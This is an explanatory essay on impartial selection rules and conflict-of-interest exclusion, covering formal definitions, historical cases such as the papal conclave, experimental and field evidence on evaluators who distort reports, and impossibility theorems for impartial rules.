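# Impartial selection and conflict-of-interest exclusion when evaluators have a stake in the outcome

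## What does it mean for a selection rule to be impartial?

Impartial selection is a topic in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into a collective decision. It concerns groups that pick winners from among their own members, using the members' opinions of one another. For example, scientists who apply for grants also review other people's applications, and the cardinals who elect a pope have chosen a fellow cardinal every time since the fourteenth century. Moulin explains in *Impartial Peer Evaluation* that such arrangements persist because only the experts who produce specialised work know enough to compare it, so a group cannot hand the task to a neutral outsider. As a result, every judge has something to win or lose. A related body of work deals with judges who are not candidates but have ties to one, such as a professor on a panel that ranks her former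 student.

An evaluator is anyone whose report helps to select or rank candidates, and a candidate is a person, proposal or system that the group may select or rank. An agent is someone who is both. The simplest report is a nomination, in which one agent states that another deserves to be selected. Some rules allow each agent a single nomination, others allow many, and others use marks or complete rankings.

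A rule is impartial if an agent's report never changes that agent's own chance of selection. Write xᵢ for the report of agent i, x₋ᵢ for the reports of everybody else, and pᵢ for the probability that the rule selects i. The rule is impartial if

pᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = pᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, any two reports xᵢ and xᵢ′ that i might hand in, and any reports x₋ᵢ from the rest. When the rule involves no chance, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the condition means that an agent who wins with one report would have won with any other. For a rule that produces a ranking, the agent's own place in it takes the part of the probability. An agent's report may still decide which of the others wins, and in a useful rule it often will.

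Requiring that an agent's chance of selection be the same whatever it reports is equivalent to requiring that no agent can gain by misreporting. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, start from the second condition, which they call strategyproofness, and arrive at the first. If one report gave an agent a better chance than another, an agent whose honest opinion was the report with the lower chance would gain by lying. Since any report might be somebody's honest opinion, the chances have to be equal. Lev, Lyon and Mattei (2024), in *Impartial Peer Selection*, use "impartial" and "strategyproof" as synonyms for this reason. An impartial rule therefore removes a motive to lie but gives agents no motive to be careful, because a thoughtless report serves them just as well as a considered one.

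### Why discarding self-evaluations is not enough

The obvious remedy for self-interest is to stop people from marking themselves. Take three agents, A, B and C, who mark one another out of ten, and let the highest average mark from the others win. Their honest marks are these:

| | for A | for B | for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 8 | 5 |
| from B | 7 | – | 5 |
| from C | 7 | 8 | – |
| average | 7 | 8 | 5 |

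B wins. If A gives B a 5 instead of an 8, B's average falls to 6.5 and A wins with an unchanged 7. Any mark below 6 would have the same result. A can win this way even though nobody marks themselves. Even C, whom both colleagues rate lowest, can win when A gives B the original 8. By giving A a 2 and B a 1, C lowers both their averages to 4.5, below C's own 5.

Plain vote-counting has the same flaw. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, prove this with an example in which every agent receives one nomination. Suppose A nominates B, B nominates C, and C nominates A, and the tie-break picks A. If A had nominated C instead, C would have won with two nominations. So even if A thinks C is best, A does better by nominating B. The same problem arises whichever agent the tie-break favours, so no choice of tie-break can repair the rule.

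One impartial rule draws an agent at random and gives the prize to whomever that agent prefers among the others. With the honest opinions in the table, A would pick B, B would pick A, and C would pick B, so B wins with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. A cannot change this probability, because A wins only if B is drawn. But B, who has the best marks, now loses a third of the time. Choosing the winner at random is also impartial, so impartiality alone does not guarantee a good choice.

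### Interest exclusion

The problem differs when the evaluators are not all candidates. *Accountable Voting* (Fujiwara-Greve, Kawada and colleagues, 2023) describes a committee of a national research fund whose eight members had to rank about twenty applicants. Two members were closely connected to two different applicants, as co-author or adviser. The committee's protocol required a connected member to leave the room while the rest discussed that applicant, but it did not specify how to vote if the discussion was inconclusive, or what to do with rankings that covered different sets of applicants.

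Their answer is a requirement on the voting rule, interest exclusion: an evaluator's opinion of candidates they have ties to must not affect the result. Let Rᵢ be the ranking that evaluator i hands in, R₋ᵢ the rankings from the others, Nᵢ the set of candidates to whom i has no tie, and f the rule that turns all the rankings into one. Interest exclusion requires that

f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) = f(Rᵢ′, R₋ᵢ) whenever Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ put the candidates in Nᵢ in the same order.

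If the professor moves her former student from last place to first, the group's ranking does not change. Her ordering of the other applicants still counts. The condition guards against hostility as well as favour, so she cannot lower the student's position either.

Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues present interest exclusion as a generalisation of an older requirement called self-exclusion, under which people's marks for themselves do not count. The average-mark rule in the example above meets self-exclusion, but A could still manipulate it, so interest exclusion does not make a rule impartial. An impartial rule can also violate interest exclusion. Under the rule that lets a randomly drawn agent choose the winner, the agent may choose a former student, who then wins. Interest exclusion keeps partisan opinions about one's own side out of the count, while impartiality prevents an agent's report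 from affecting that agent's own success, directly or indirectly. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim for strategyproof rules, and their main concern is with evaluators who may have ties to several candidates at once.

### Three kinds of stake

An evaluator may have a stake because they are also a candidate. Impartial rules exist for this case, which is the easiest to recognise because the list of candidates is public and each agent has one known interest, being selected.

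An evaluator may instead have a tie to a candidate. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues count only verifiable connections that would make outsiders suspect bias: co-authors, advisers and their students, or a judge and a contestant from the same country in sport or music. They also count documented rivalries, such as those between members of opposing teams. The theory excludes secret friendships and grudges because a single round of voting offers no way to make people reveal them.

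Finally, a candidate may have chosen the evaluator or may be paying them, as when a company hires an auditor to check its accounts. The auditor's stake comes from the engagement and the hope of another one, even though the auditor is not competing for anything the audit awards and may have had no earlier connection with the company. Neither interest exclusion nor impartiality fits this case well. A recorded fee could count as a verifiable connection, in which case interest exclusion would discard the auditor's opinion of its client and leave nothing to count if the auditor examined nobody else. Impartiality makes an agent's own selection independent of the agent's report, but the auditor is not up for selection, and its fee may still depend on its report. The client also chooses the auditor before there is any report for a rule to process.

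### The central assumption

The theory of impartial selection depends on a restriction on what agents want. In Holzman and Moulin's formulation, an agent's selfish interest concerns only whether she gets the prize herself. She has a disinterested opinion about who should get it if she doesn't, and the group wants to learn that opinion. The same rules work for assigning an honour or a chore, because it doesn't matter whether she wants the prize or wants to avoid it.

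The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, holds that when there are at least three possible winners and voters may have any preferences, every rule that uses no chance and is not a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter for lying. Alon and colleagues point out that they avoid this problem by restricting the agents' preferences. In their model, an agent receives a utility of one if selected and zero otherwise. They regard this as the limiting case of agents who care a great deal about their own selection and very little about the rest of the outcome.

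Alon and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, under which an agent gains one unit from being selected and a further β for each selected colleague whom she sincerely supports. They find that the guarantees for their main rule carry over. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent's extra concern in that model is for the people she thinks deserve to win, which gives her a reason to report her opinion honestly.

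An impartial rule prevents agents from affecting their own chance of selection, but they may also care who else is selected. An agent may nominate a brother, and the rule will count that nomination like any other. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, conclude from the empirical literature that nepotism is common, and note that most models leave it out. Two agents can also trade nominations, so that each improves the other's chance. Preventing such pacts requires a separate and stronger condition than impartiality.

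### Where the idea comes from

The practical problem dates back to Athens in the fifth century BC, where citizens could vote to expel someone from the city for a time, a procedure known as ostracism. They scratched names on pottery shards, and the man with the most votes had to leave if the count reached a quota. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, observe that a citizen who feared expulsion had a reason to vote for somebody else who was likely to collect many votes, whatever he thought of that person. They present this as plausible but cite no record of anyone doing it. The central assumption looks realistic at least in this case, since a citizen's fear of being exiled would probably outweigh any interest in who else might be.

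The Catholic Church built a safeguard against self-voting into its ballot. *An axiomatic analysis of the papal conclave* (Mackenzie, 2019) traces the history through Church legislation. The Third Lateran Council of 1179 ruled that a pope needs the votes of two thirds of the cardinals, to prevent schism. In 1621 Gregory XV forbade cardinals to vote for themselves, and in 1622 he introduced a ballot that made the ban enforceable while keeping votes secret. Each cardinal wrote his own name and his nominee's, then folded and sealed the paper so that only the nominee's name was visible. The signatures were checked only if someone received exactly the minimum number of votes needed to win, to see whether he had voted for himself.

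Under those rules, a single round of voting was impartial because a cardinal's own ballot could not affect whether he was elected. With 120 electors, he needed votes from 80 colleagues, and if he had only 79 he could not supply the missing vote himself. Withholding his vote from a rival did not help him either, because he still needed 80 votes from others however the rival fared.

In 1945, Pius XII removed the signatures from the ballot, which made the ban on voting for oneself unenforceable. He also raised the threshold to two thirds plus one, or 81 votes in the example, so that a winner needs at least 80 votes from other people. This does not restore impartiality, because a cardinal with 80 votes from his colleagues can add the last one himself. Later popes reversed the increase in 1962, reinstated it in 1975 and reversed it again in 1996, leaving a two-thirds rule with a ballot on which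 a cardinal can vote for himself. Mackenzie recommends returning to the 1621 format. He infers from oaths and decrees that Gregory XV wanted to shield electors from their own ambition, and the inference is well supported. He also acknowledges that impartiality covers little here, since a cardinal may block a colleague in one round in the hope of winning a later one, and protection from bribes and threats has to come from the secrecy of the ballot.

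Impartiality as a formal condition dates from *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), which considers partners who must divide a profit when nobody outside the partnership can say who contributed what. Each partner reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another, which removes overt partiality. A partner could still be covertly partial by shading the report about others to enlarge their own share, as A does by giving B a low mark in the earlier example. The impartiality condition prevents this by making each partner's share depend only on the other partners' reports. If some division agrees with every report, the paper also requires the rule to choose it.

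With three partners, exactly one rule meets these conditions. A's share is 1/(1 + b + c), where b is how much B thinks C deserves and c is how much C thinks B deserves, both as multiples of A's share. The other two shares follow the same pattern. If all agree that A deserves twice as much as B and twice as much as C, then b and c are both one half, A receives 50 cents, and B and C receive 25 each. If A alone then changes her report to say that B deserves twice as much as C, she still receives 50 cents, but B's share rises to about 28.6 cents and C's falls to 20, so roughly 1.4 cents are not paid out. With three partners, the rule pays out the whole dollar only when the reports agree.

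Four or more partners can avoid the waste. The paper's method cuts the dollar into as many parts as there are partners and assigns one partner to each part. The others divide that part among themselves without using the assigned partner's opinion, and the assigned partner takes whatever is left.

A prize that only one person can hold cannot be divided this way. Two papers founded the study of this problem independently of money. Alon and colleagues looked for impartial rules whose winners receive close to the largest possible number of nominations, and Holzman and Moulin examined which other reasonable properties an impartial rule can have.

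## Do evaluators with a stake in the result distort their reports?

An evaluator may give a rival a low mark to gain an advantage, because the rival's work is poor, or because the evaluator misjudged it. To separate distortion from honest opinion, researchers need to compare the evaluator's marks with those of evaluators who have nothing to gain, or with an independent measurement of what the evaluators judged.

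Honest errors are common enough that a researcher who measured only accuracy could mistake them for cheating. Olckers and Walsh describe a survey in Abidjan that asked people to rank their neighbours from poorest to richest. Many of the rankings were circular, such as placing A below B, B below C, and C below A, and the rankings agreed only weakly with other measures of wealth.

### Contests in the laboratory

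*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes a small experiment modeled on scientific publishing. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, and each chose an exhibition to submit to, as a scientist chooses a journal. In every round, each participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had made them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for their makers. In one condition every displayed picture earned a fixed sum, while in the other the successful artists shared the reward.

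When participants had to divide the reward, they gave lower scores to direct competitors (people who had submitted to the same exhibition) than to everyone else. When the reward was fixed and the number of winners was unlimited, they scored the two groups about equally. If the low scores arose because people who choose the same exhibition also draw similar pictures, or worse ones, the gap should have appeared in both conditions.

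Competition also made reviewers agree with one another less, but the pictures became more varied and innovative. In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti writes that the team also asked 620 outsiders to rate the pictures. By the outsiders' ratings, reviewers under competition rejected more good work, and the higher rejection rate did not improve the average quality of what they accepted. The participants were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. A scientist may gain more from getting a rival's paper rejected but also has more to lose if an editor notices, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be at a real journal.

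A follow-up produced more mixed results. Balietti and Riedl (2021), in *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production*, ran the game online in groups of nine for twelve rounds and analysed data from 171 participants. Some groups had three identical exhibitions, each offering up to two prizes of 250 tokens. The others had a top exhibition with one prize of 500, a middle one with two of 250 and a bottom one with four of 125. They called a review strategic if it gave a direct competitor less than 0.5 out of 10, and expected unequal prizes to produce more such reviews. The overall rate was about the same in both kinds of group, but where prizes were unequal, strategic reviews were concentrated in the top exhibition. The estimated coefficient for each of the lower exhibitions was −0.56, which in a standard logistic model means the odds of a strategic review were about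 43 per cent lower there than at the top.

Balietti and Riedl count this as support for their hypothesis, but it supports a narrower claim, that people sabotage more when they compete for the biggest prize. Every group in the study was competitive, so the result does not show that competition is harmless elsewhere. Their measure is imperfect because a score near zero may be an honest opinion of a bad picture. The analysis also left out every group that lost a member, which happened in half of the sessions with unequal prizes and in 15 per cent of the others. People who had fallen behind in earnings were the most likely to quit, so the remaining groups may not be typical.

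Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that sabotage rose as the gap between winners' and losers' pay widened. It fell when the experimenters called it "sabotage". Their experiment studied destructive acts against rivals rather than false evaluations, so it is better evidence about motives to harm rivals than about distorted reports.

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), 224 student participants printed letters, addressed envelopes by hand and sealed them. Each participant then counted the letters that seven others had finished and rated the quality of their work. When these reports decided who received a bonus, participants undercounted their rivals' letters and marked down the quality. They used the quality ratings more than the counts to hurt their rivals. A false count is easy to expose, but nobody can prove that a harsh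 opinion of someone's handwriting is insincere, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on catching dishonest evaluators.

The sabotage also undermined the contest's purpose, because a tournament made people work harder than piece-rate pay did only when there was no "office politics", the researchers' term for rivals marking one another down. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), a working-paper version of the study, adds that the benefit shrank further after an independent auditor rated the output, because the work tended to become careless.

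People also seem to notice exactly whom they are competing against. In an experiment with 200 students that Olckers and Walsh describe, groups of two men and two women did tasks for pay, and the two best performers according to their peers earned more. In one version, at least one of the higher payments had to go to a woman, which made the women each other's closest rivals. Participants in that version were more likely to under-report women's output, and women's reports about other women accounted for the difference. The men sabotaged women and men equally.

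### Promotions, grants and family ties

Outside the laboratory, the prizes are larger and the evaluators know one another. Olckers and Walsh report a study by Huang, Shum, Wu and Xiao of 432 employees who graded their co-workers. Employees gave lower grades to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of colleagues who were not. Rivalry is the most likely explanation, but colleagues in line for the same promotion may also do similar work and know each other's weaknesses, which could lower the grades too.

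In an experiment published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth asked 1,345 small entrepreneurs in India to each rank five fellow entrepreneurs on measures such as profitability. They told some participants that the rankings would affect who received a business grant, and told others that the rankings would have no effect. They also gave out grants by lottery, which let them check whether entrepreneurs ranked highly by their peers made better use of the money.

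The entrepreneurs knew a great deal about each other. The grants earned an average return of about 9.4 per cent a month, but the researchers estimate 24 to 30 per cent for entrepreneurs ranked in the top third by their peers. The rankings became substantially less accurate when a grant depended on them. Participants already tended to rank friends and relatives too high, and they did so more when money was at stake, which an impartial rule would not have stopped.

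Paying for accuracy helped. The researchers used peer prediction, which sets each person's payment by comparing their report with other people's reports about the same entrepreneur, so nobody needs to know the true answer when the payment is made. According to Olckers and Walsh, the payments discouraged favouritism without requiring the organisers to know who was related to whom. The method depends on people having useful knowledge to report. In another study, 300 residents agreed about which neighbours were needy, but their rankings reflected long-term circumstances and missed the people in immediate need. A payment based on other people's reports may not correct a mistake that everyone shares.

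Favouritism also occurs when the evaluators are not competing for the prize. Olckers and Walsh cite research showing that village chiefs in Malawi were more likely to give food subsidies to family members, and that a committee assigning local business loans favoured its own social connections. But they point out that some of the studies that document favouritism still defend local selection. The usual alternative, an outside committee that reads applications, may cost more and choose less well, even after allowing for the local evaluators' bias. So evidence of distorted reports is not enough to show that a group should stop using local evaluators.

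### Detecting strategic rankings

An evaluator can gain by marking down every rival when a rule averages scores, but not when she must rank them, because one of them has to come first. With rankings, the best manipulation depends on where her own work stands, since the rivals to push down are those closest to it. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, use this to build a statistical test for manipulation. A strategic evaluator's ranking would change with which work was her own, unlike an honest evaluator's.

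Suppose that each evaluator i has one work in the competition and ranks a few of the others. Let posᵢ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) be the final place of i's own work when i hands in the ranking Rᵢ and everybody else hands in R₋ᵢ, with 1 as the best place. The test computes

T = Σᵢ [ posᵢ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) − average of posᵢ(R̃, R₋ᵢ) ]

where the average runs over every possible ordering R̃ of the works that i judged. If T is negative, the evaluators' rankings helped their own works more than random rankings would have. This could still be luck, because an honest ranking sometimes happens to benefit the person who wrote it. The test therefore shuffles the ownership of the works, making sure that no evaluator "owns" a work that they judged, and computes T again for each shuffle. If the real T is among the lowest 5 per cent of these values, the test signals manipulation.

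Stelmakh and colleagues prove that if everyone is honest, a test set at 5 per cent gives a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever rule combines the rankings. When evaluators don't take their own works into account, the real pattern of ownership is no different from a shuffled one, so its T has no reason to be unusually low. The proof assumes that organisers assign works to evaluators at random, apart from known conflicts of interest, and that evaluators' honest errors are unrelated to the works they submitted. The second assumption is doubtful in a classroom, where the best students may also be the most reliable graders, but the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit when the researchers simulated this pattern.

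To see whether the test could catch real manipulators, they recruited 55 students from a graduate course on artificial intelligence and told them to cheat. Each student played one of 20 contestants with a known value from 1 to 20, and ranked four others. For the first four rounds, the students knew that their opponents were computer players who always ranked honestly. In the fifth they played against each other. The researchers then repeatedly drew 20 of the students, one for each contestant, and recorded how often the test signalled manipulation:

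| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with honest rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The honest rankings in the first row could come from a teacher who has marked the same homework. The test uses them to measure how much each student's ranking would help against honest opponents. If they aren't available, it has to use the other students' rankings, which are also strategic, and a trick that works against honest rankings may fail against strategic ones. Simulations with many other assignments of who judges whom suggest that the 9 per cent in the fifth round was bad luck. In the same simulations, the test without honest rankings did somewhat better than chance but was still much weaker than the test with them.

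In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96 per cent were placing their closest rivals last. This shows how quickly people can learn to manipulate when they receive feedback, but not how many would choose to, because the students were following instructions. The test detects only successful manipulation, so a group that manipulated ineffectively would pass. Because it assesses the group as a whole, it cannot identify which individuals manipulated.

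### Conferences where authors also review

Machine learning conferences are an obvious place to look for distorted reports, because many reviewers have also submitted papers. In documented cases, researchers have traded favourable reviews, sometimes in rings of three or more, but these cases do not show how common the practice is. Olckers and Walsh note evidence that such rings are hard to detect.

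Recent work has mostly simulated the problem. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) argues that reviewers become competitors when a rule uses review scores to decide who gets access. It compares how often simulated reviewers inside and outside collusion rings take opportunities for sabotage. A simulation can show what would happen if reviewers responded to such a rule in a certain way, but not whether real reviewers respond that way.

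A related question is whether authors can judge their own papers. At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), researchers asked authors to rank their own submissions and used the rankings to adjust the review scores. *Rejoinder* (2026) reports that the adjustment reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the only two authors who ranked 17 papers. The authors' opinions of their own work were therefore useful, but their rankings did not affect which papers were accepted.

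Critics of the experiment worried that authors would rank their papers differently if the rankings counted. For example, an author confident that one paper will be accepted might rank it below a borderline paper to help the weaker one. A trial at ICML 2026 has begun to use adjusted scores in real decisions. Comparing the two years could show whether the rankings become less informative when they count, although the authors and papers will also differ.

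### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

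Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

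Under the old arrangement, auditors routinely filed false reports. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particle emissions, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it did not. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

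The experiment does not show which change was responsible, because every auditor in the reformed group experienced several at once. Random assignment stopped plants from dismissing honest auditors, the central fee ended plants' control over the money, and repeat visits could expose false readings. Pay for accuracy came later, but it applied to the whole group, and by then auditors had a year's experience of the new system. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors. But a regulator that copied the central fee without the repeat visits could not count on the same result.

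### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays for the rating, but until the 1970s the agencies earned their money from investors. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970 and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in a 2012 paper, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*

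The study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers would not by itself explain why S&P moved towards Moody's. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected a larger fee or the bond was of lower credit quality.

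The payment arrangements were not randomly assigned, and S&P might have revised its methods in 1974 for other reasons. But the pattern across bonds is hard to explain unless the fees mattered. The evidence about accuracy is weaker. S&P may have been too strict before the switch, so its higher ratings afterwards were not necessarily less accurate, and the comparison with Moody's cannot settle this. In Gujarat, by contrast, independent measurements showed directly that the auditors' reports were false.

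### Which stake has the stronger evidence?

The evidence is stronger for evaluators who depend on the party they judge, even though there are fewer studies of them here. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers checked reports that professionals made in their normal work against physical measurements and found that most violations went unreported. The history of bond ratings supports the same conclusion in a very different industry. The laboratory experiments on agents who compete with one another isolate the effect of the stake better than the Gujarat experiment did, and they leave little doubt that some people will mark down a rival. But they mostly involve students and small prizes, and the field studies of promotions and grants provide less evidence about how much damage the distortion does.

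## What can no impartial rule achieve when the number of winners is fixed?

If a rule uses no chance and must always pick a winner, impartiality can force a bad choice even with only two agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 nominate each other, and the rule picks 1. Agent 2 then withdraws its nomination. Agent 2 must still lose, because under an impartial rule an agent's own report can't affect whether it wins. So 1 wins with no nominations, although 2 has one. If the rule had picked 2 instead, the same argument would work with the names swapped. Alon and colleagues give this proof for groups of any size, since extra agents who nominate nobody make no difference.

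The proof relies on agent 2 being free to nominate nobody. A group could instead require every agent to nominate exactly one colleague, but Holzman and Moulin show that a different problem then appears.

### One nomination each

Holzman and Moulin consider two requirements, both of which ordinary vote-counting satisfies:

- Positive unanimity: an agent whom all the others nominate always wins.
- Negative unanimity: an agent whom nobody nominates never wins.

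They prove that no impartial rule satisfies both. The general proof is difficult, but their version for four agents is easy to follow.

Suppose some impartial rule did satisfy both requirements. Shuffle the agents' names at random before applying it, then translate the result back. This produces a lottery that is still impartial and still meets both requirements, but now agents in equivalent positions have equal chances. Consider four situations:

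| | A nominates | B nominates | C nominates | D nominates | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | B | C | D | A | 1/4 each |
| Situation 2 | C | C | A | A | A 1/2, C 1/2 |
| Situation 3 | B | C | A | A | A 1/2, B 1/4, C 1/4 |
| Situation 4 | B | A | A | A | A 3/4, B 1/4 |

In situation 1 the nominations form a circle, so all four agents have the same chance. In situation 2 nobody nominates B or D, and A and C are in equivalent positions, so A and C each have a 1/2 chance. Situation 3 differs from situation 1 only in C's nomination, so C's chance must still be 1/4. It differs from situation 2 only in A's nomination, so A's chance must still be 1/2. D has no nominations, which leaves 1/4 for B. Situation 4 differs from situation 3 only in B's nomination, so B keeps that 1/4. In situation 4 all the others nominate A, so A should win for certain but has only a 3/4 chance.

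With n agents, the unanimous favourite wins with probability (n − 1)/n. The probability is the same when a randomly drawn agent chooses the winner, because the favourite then loses only if they are the agent drawn.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) summarises the result: an impartial rule that does not use chance must sometimes choose an agent with no nominations, or an agent with one nomination when another agent has all the rest. For example, if 99 out of 100 agents nominate A, the rule could choose the agent whose only nomination came from A.

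An impartial rule can meet either requirement on its own. One rule names a default agent in advance and ignores that agent's nomination. If any other agent gets an absolute majority, that agent wins. Otherwise the default agent wins, even with no nominations. A variant lets one special agent choose the default. The default then always has at least one nomination, but the special agent can never win, even if everyone else nominates them.

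Holzman and Moulin also derive a version of the theorem that does not assume positive unanimity. It assumes instead that every agent can win in at least one situation, and that an extra nomination never turns a winner into a loser. If A wins in some situation and the other agents switch their nominations to A one at a time, A keeps winning, so A must also win when everyone else nominates A. Any impartial rule with these two properties therefore satisfies positive unanimity, and must sometimes give the prize to someone nobody nominated.

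### Why the ballots need names

Holzman and Moulin prove that if an impartial rule depends only on how many nominations each agent received, and not on who cast them, as in most elections, it must choose the same winner every time.

To see why, suppose one nomination moves from A to B and all other totals stay the same. The rule uses only the totals, so the result is the same as if C had moved the nomination. Under an impartial rule, C's own nomination cannot affect whether C wins, so the move cannot either. (A few extreme totals need an extra step.) Repeating this argument shows that whether C wins can depend only on C's own total, and the same is true of everyone else.

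Suppose that A wins when every agent has one nomination, and that B wins with three nominations in some other case. In a third case, where A has one nomination and B has three, both would have to win, but there is only one prize.

An impartial rule that responds to nominations must therefore treat some agents' nominations differently from others', which requires knowing who cast them. Apart from its check for self-votes, the papal ballot of 1621 used only vote totals, but it could still be impartial because a round could end without a winner.

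More elaborate ballots do not remove the difficulty. If agents may list several colleagues, the rule must still work when each lists only one. With three agents and any ballot format, an impartial rule that doesn't use chance either always picks the same winner or lets one agent choose between the other two.

### The district rule

Holzman and Moulin's main constructive proposal spreads influence more evenly than a rule with one powerful or one passive agent. It needs at least seven agents and works as follows:

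1. Divide the agents into two or more districts, and name one member of the first district as the default agent. Everyone may nominate a colleague from any district.
2. In each district, look for a local winner, meaning a member with more than half of that district's nominations. In the first district, leave out the default agent's nomination at this step.
3. If there is no local winner anywhere, the default agent gets the prize. If there is exactly one, that agent gets it.
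4. If there are several, count only the nominations from agents who are not local winners. The local winner with the most of these gets the prize, and a fixed order of districts settles ties.

Suppose the first district contains A, B, C and the default agent D, and the second contains E, F and G. B and C nominate A, while F and G nominate E. A and E are local winners, so their own nominations no longer count. The nominations from B, C, F and G split evenly between A and E, so D decides the result by nominating one of them.

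The rule is impartial because winners cannot lose by changing their own nominations. A's status as local winner depends on other people's nominations. A cannot create a second local winner in the same district, since two agents cannot both have a majority, and cannot affect who wins locally elsewhere. A's nomination also doesn't matter in the final count. If D wins by default, D cannot change that result, because step 2 ignores D's nomination. A loser cannot win by changing a nomination either, since changing it back would then make a winner lose, which cannot happen.

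The rule satisfies positive unanimity but violates negative unanimity. If A, B and C nominate one another in a circle, and E, F and G do the same, no district has a local winner. D then wins with no nominations, although everyone else has at least one.

Under this rule, every agent can affect whether any other agent wins, but an agent in one district can never decide between two candidates from another district. Holzman and Moulin describe a version without this restriction but consider it too complex for practical use. They think the simpler rule suits a scientific prize open to several fields, where each field can first look for its own strong candidate.

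### Several winners

Alon and colleagues show that even when nine out of ten agents win, no impartial rule without chance can always avoid leaving out the only agent with any nominations. Having many prizes therefore does not remove the problem.

Their theorem concerns exact rules, which always select the same number of winners k, with k smaller than the number of agents. Agents may nominate as many colleagues as they like, or none. A rule is α-optimal if, in every situation,

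nominations for the winners ≥ α × nominations for the k most-nominated agents.

By the theorem, no deterministic, exact impartial rule is α-optimal for any fixed α above zero, so no such rule can guarantee even one per cent of the best possible total.

A rule must award two prizes among three agents, A, B and Z. When nobody nominates anybody, it must still pick two winners, say A and B. Now A and B each choose whether to nominate Z, while Z nominates nobody. If at least one of them nominates Z, Z is the only agent with a nomination, so a rule with any guarantee must select Z.

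| Who nominates Z? | Winners |
|---|---|
| nobody | A and B |
| only A | A and Z |
| only B | B and Z |
| both | Z alone |

A wins when nobody nominates Z, so A must also win when only A nominates Z. The same is true of B. When both nominate Z, A must lose, because A would lose if only B nominated Z. B must lose by the same reasoning. That leaves only Z, but the rule has to award two prizes.

For larger groups, Alon and colleagues replace this table with a count. Let Z be an agent who loses when there are no nominations. Each of the other n − 1 agents either nominates Z or stays silent, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ situations. Z must win in all of them except the one where everyone is silent, so Z wins an odd number of times. For any other agent, the situations form pairs that differ only in whether that agent nominates Z. Impartiality means the agent wins in both situations in a pair or in neither,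 and so wins an even number of times. The total number of wins is therefore odd. But the rule awards k prizes in each situation, so the total must be k × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is even.

Neither this theorem nor Holzman and Moulin's implies the other. Alon and colleagues cover any number of prizes, but their proof requires that agents be able to abstain. Holzman and Moulin cover a single prize and require everyone to nominate somebody. In their setting, an impartial rule can satisfy negative unanimity, but not both negative and positive unanimity.

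### Which assumptions do the results need?

The theorem of Alon and colleagues does not extend to lotteries, which can guarantee a positive share of the best total on average. For one winner, Fischer and Klimm show that the largest share a lottery can guarantee is one half. But the conflict between positive and negative unanimity remains even with lotteries, because Holzman and Moulin prove it by first turning the rule into a lottery.

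Letting the number of winners vary helps in some cases. In the table above, the contradiction disappears if the rule can select Z alone. With one nomination each and one prize, a rule that withholds the prize unless somebody has an absolute majority is impartial, meets both unanimity requirements and can use anonymous ballots, but it will often select nobody. For several winners, *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) reports that impartial rules without chance can guarantee a positive share of the best total if they may sometimes select fewer than k agents.

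Another way to avoid the impossibility is to bar some agents from winning. Under single nominations, excluding one agent is enough, and that agent then chooses the default. The theorem of Alon and colleagues is harder to avoid, because the counting argument still applies as long as more agents remain eligible than there are prizes and their nominations of one another count towards the total. To avoid it, the group would have to separate judges from candidates completely, which is impractical when only the candidates are qualified to judge.

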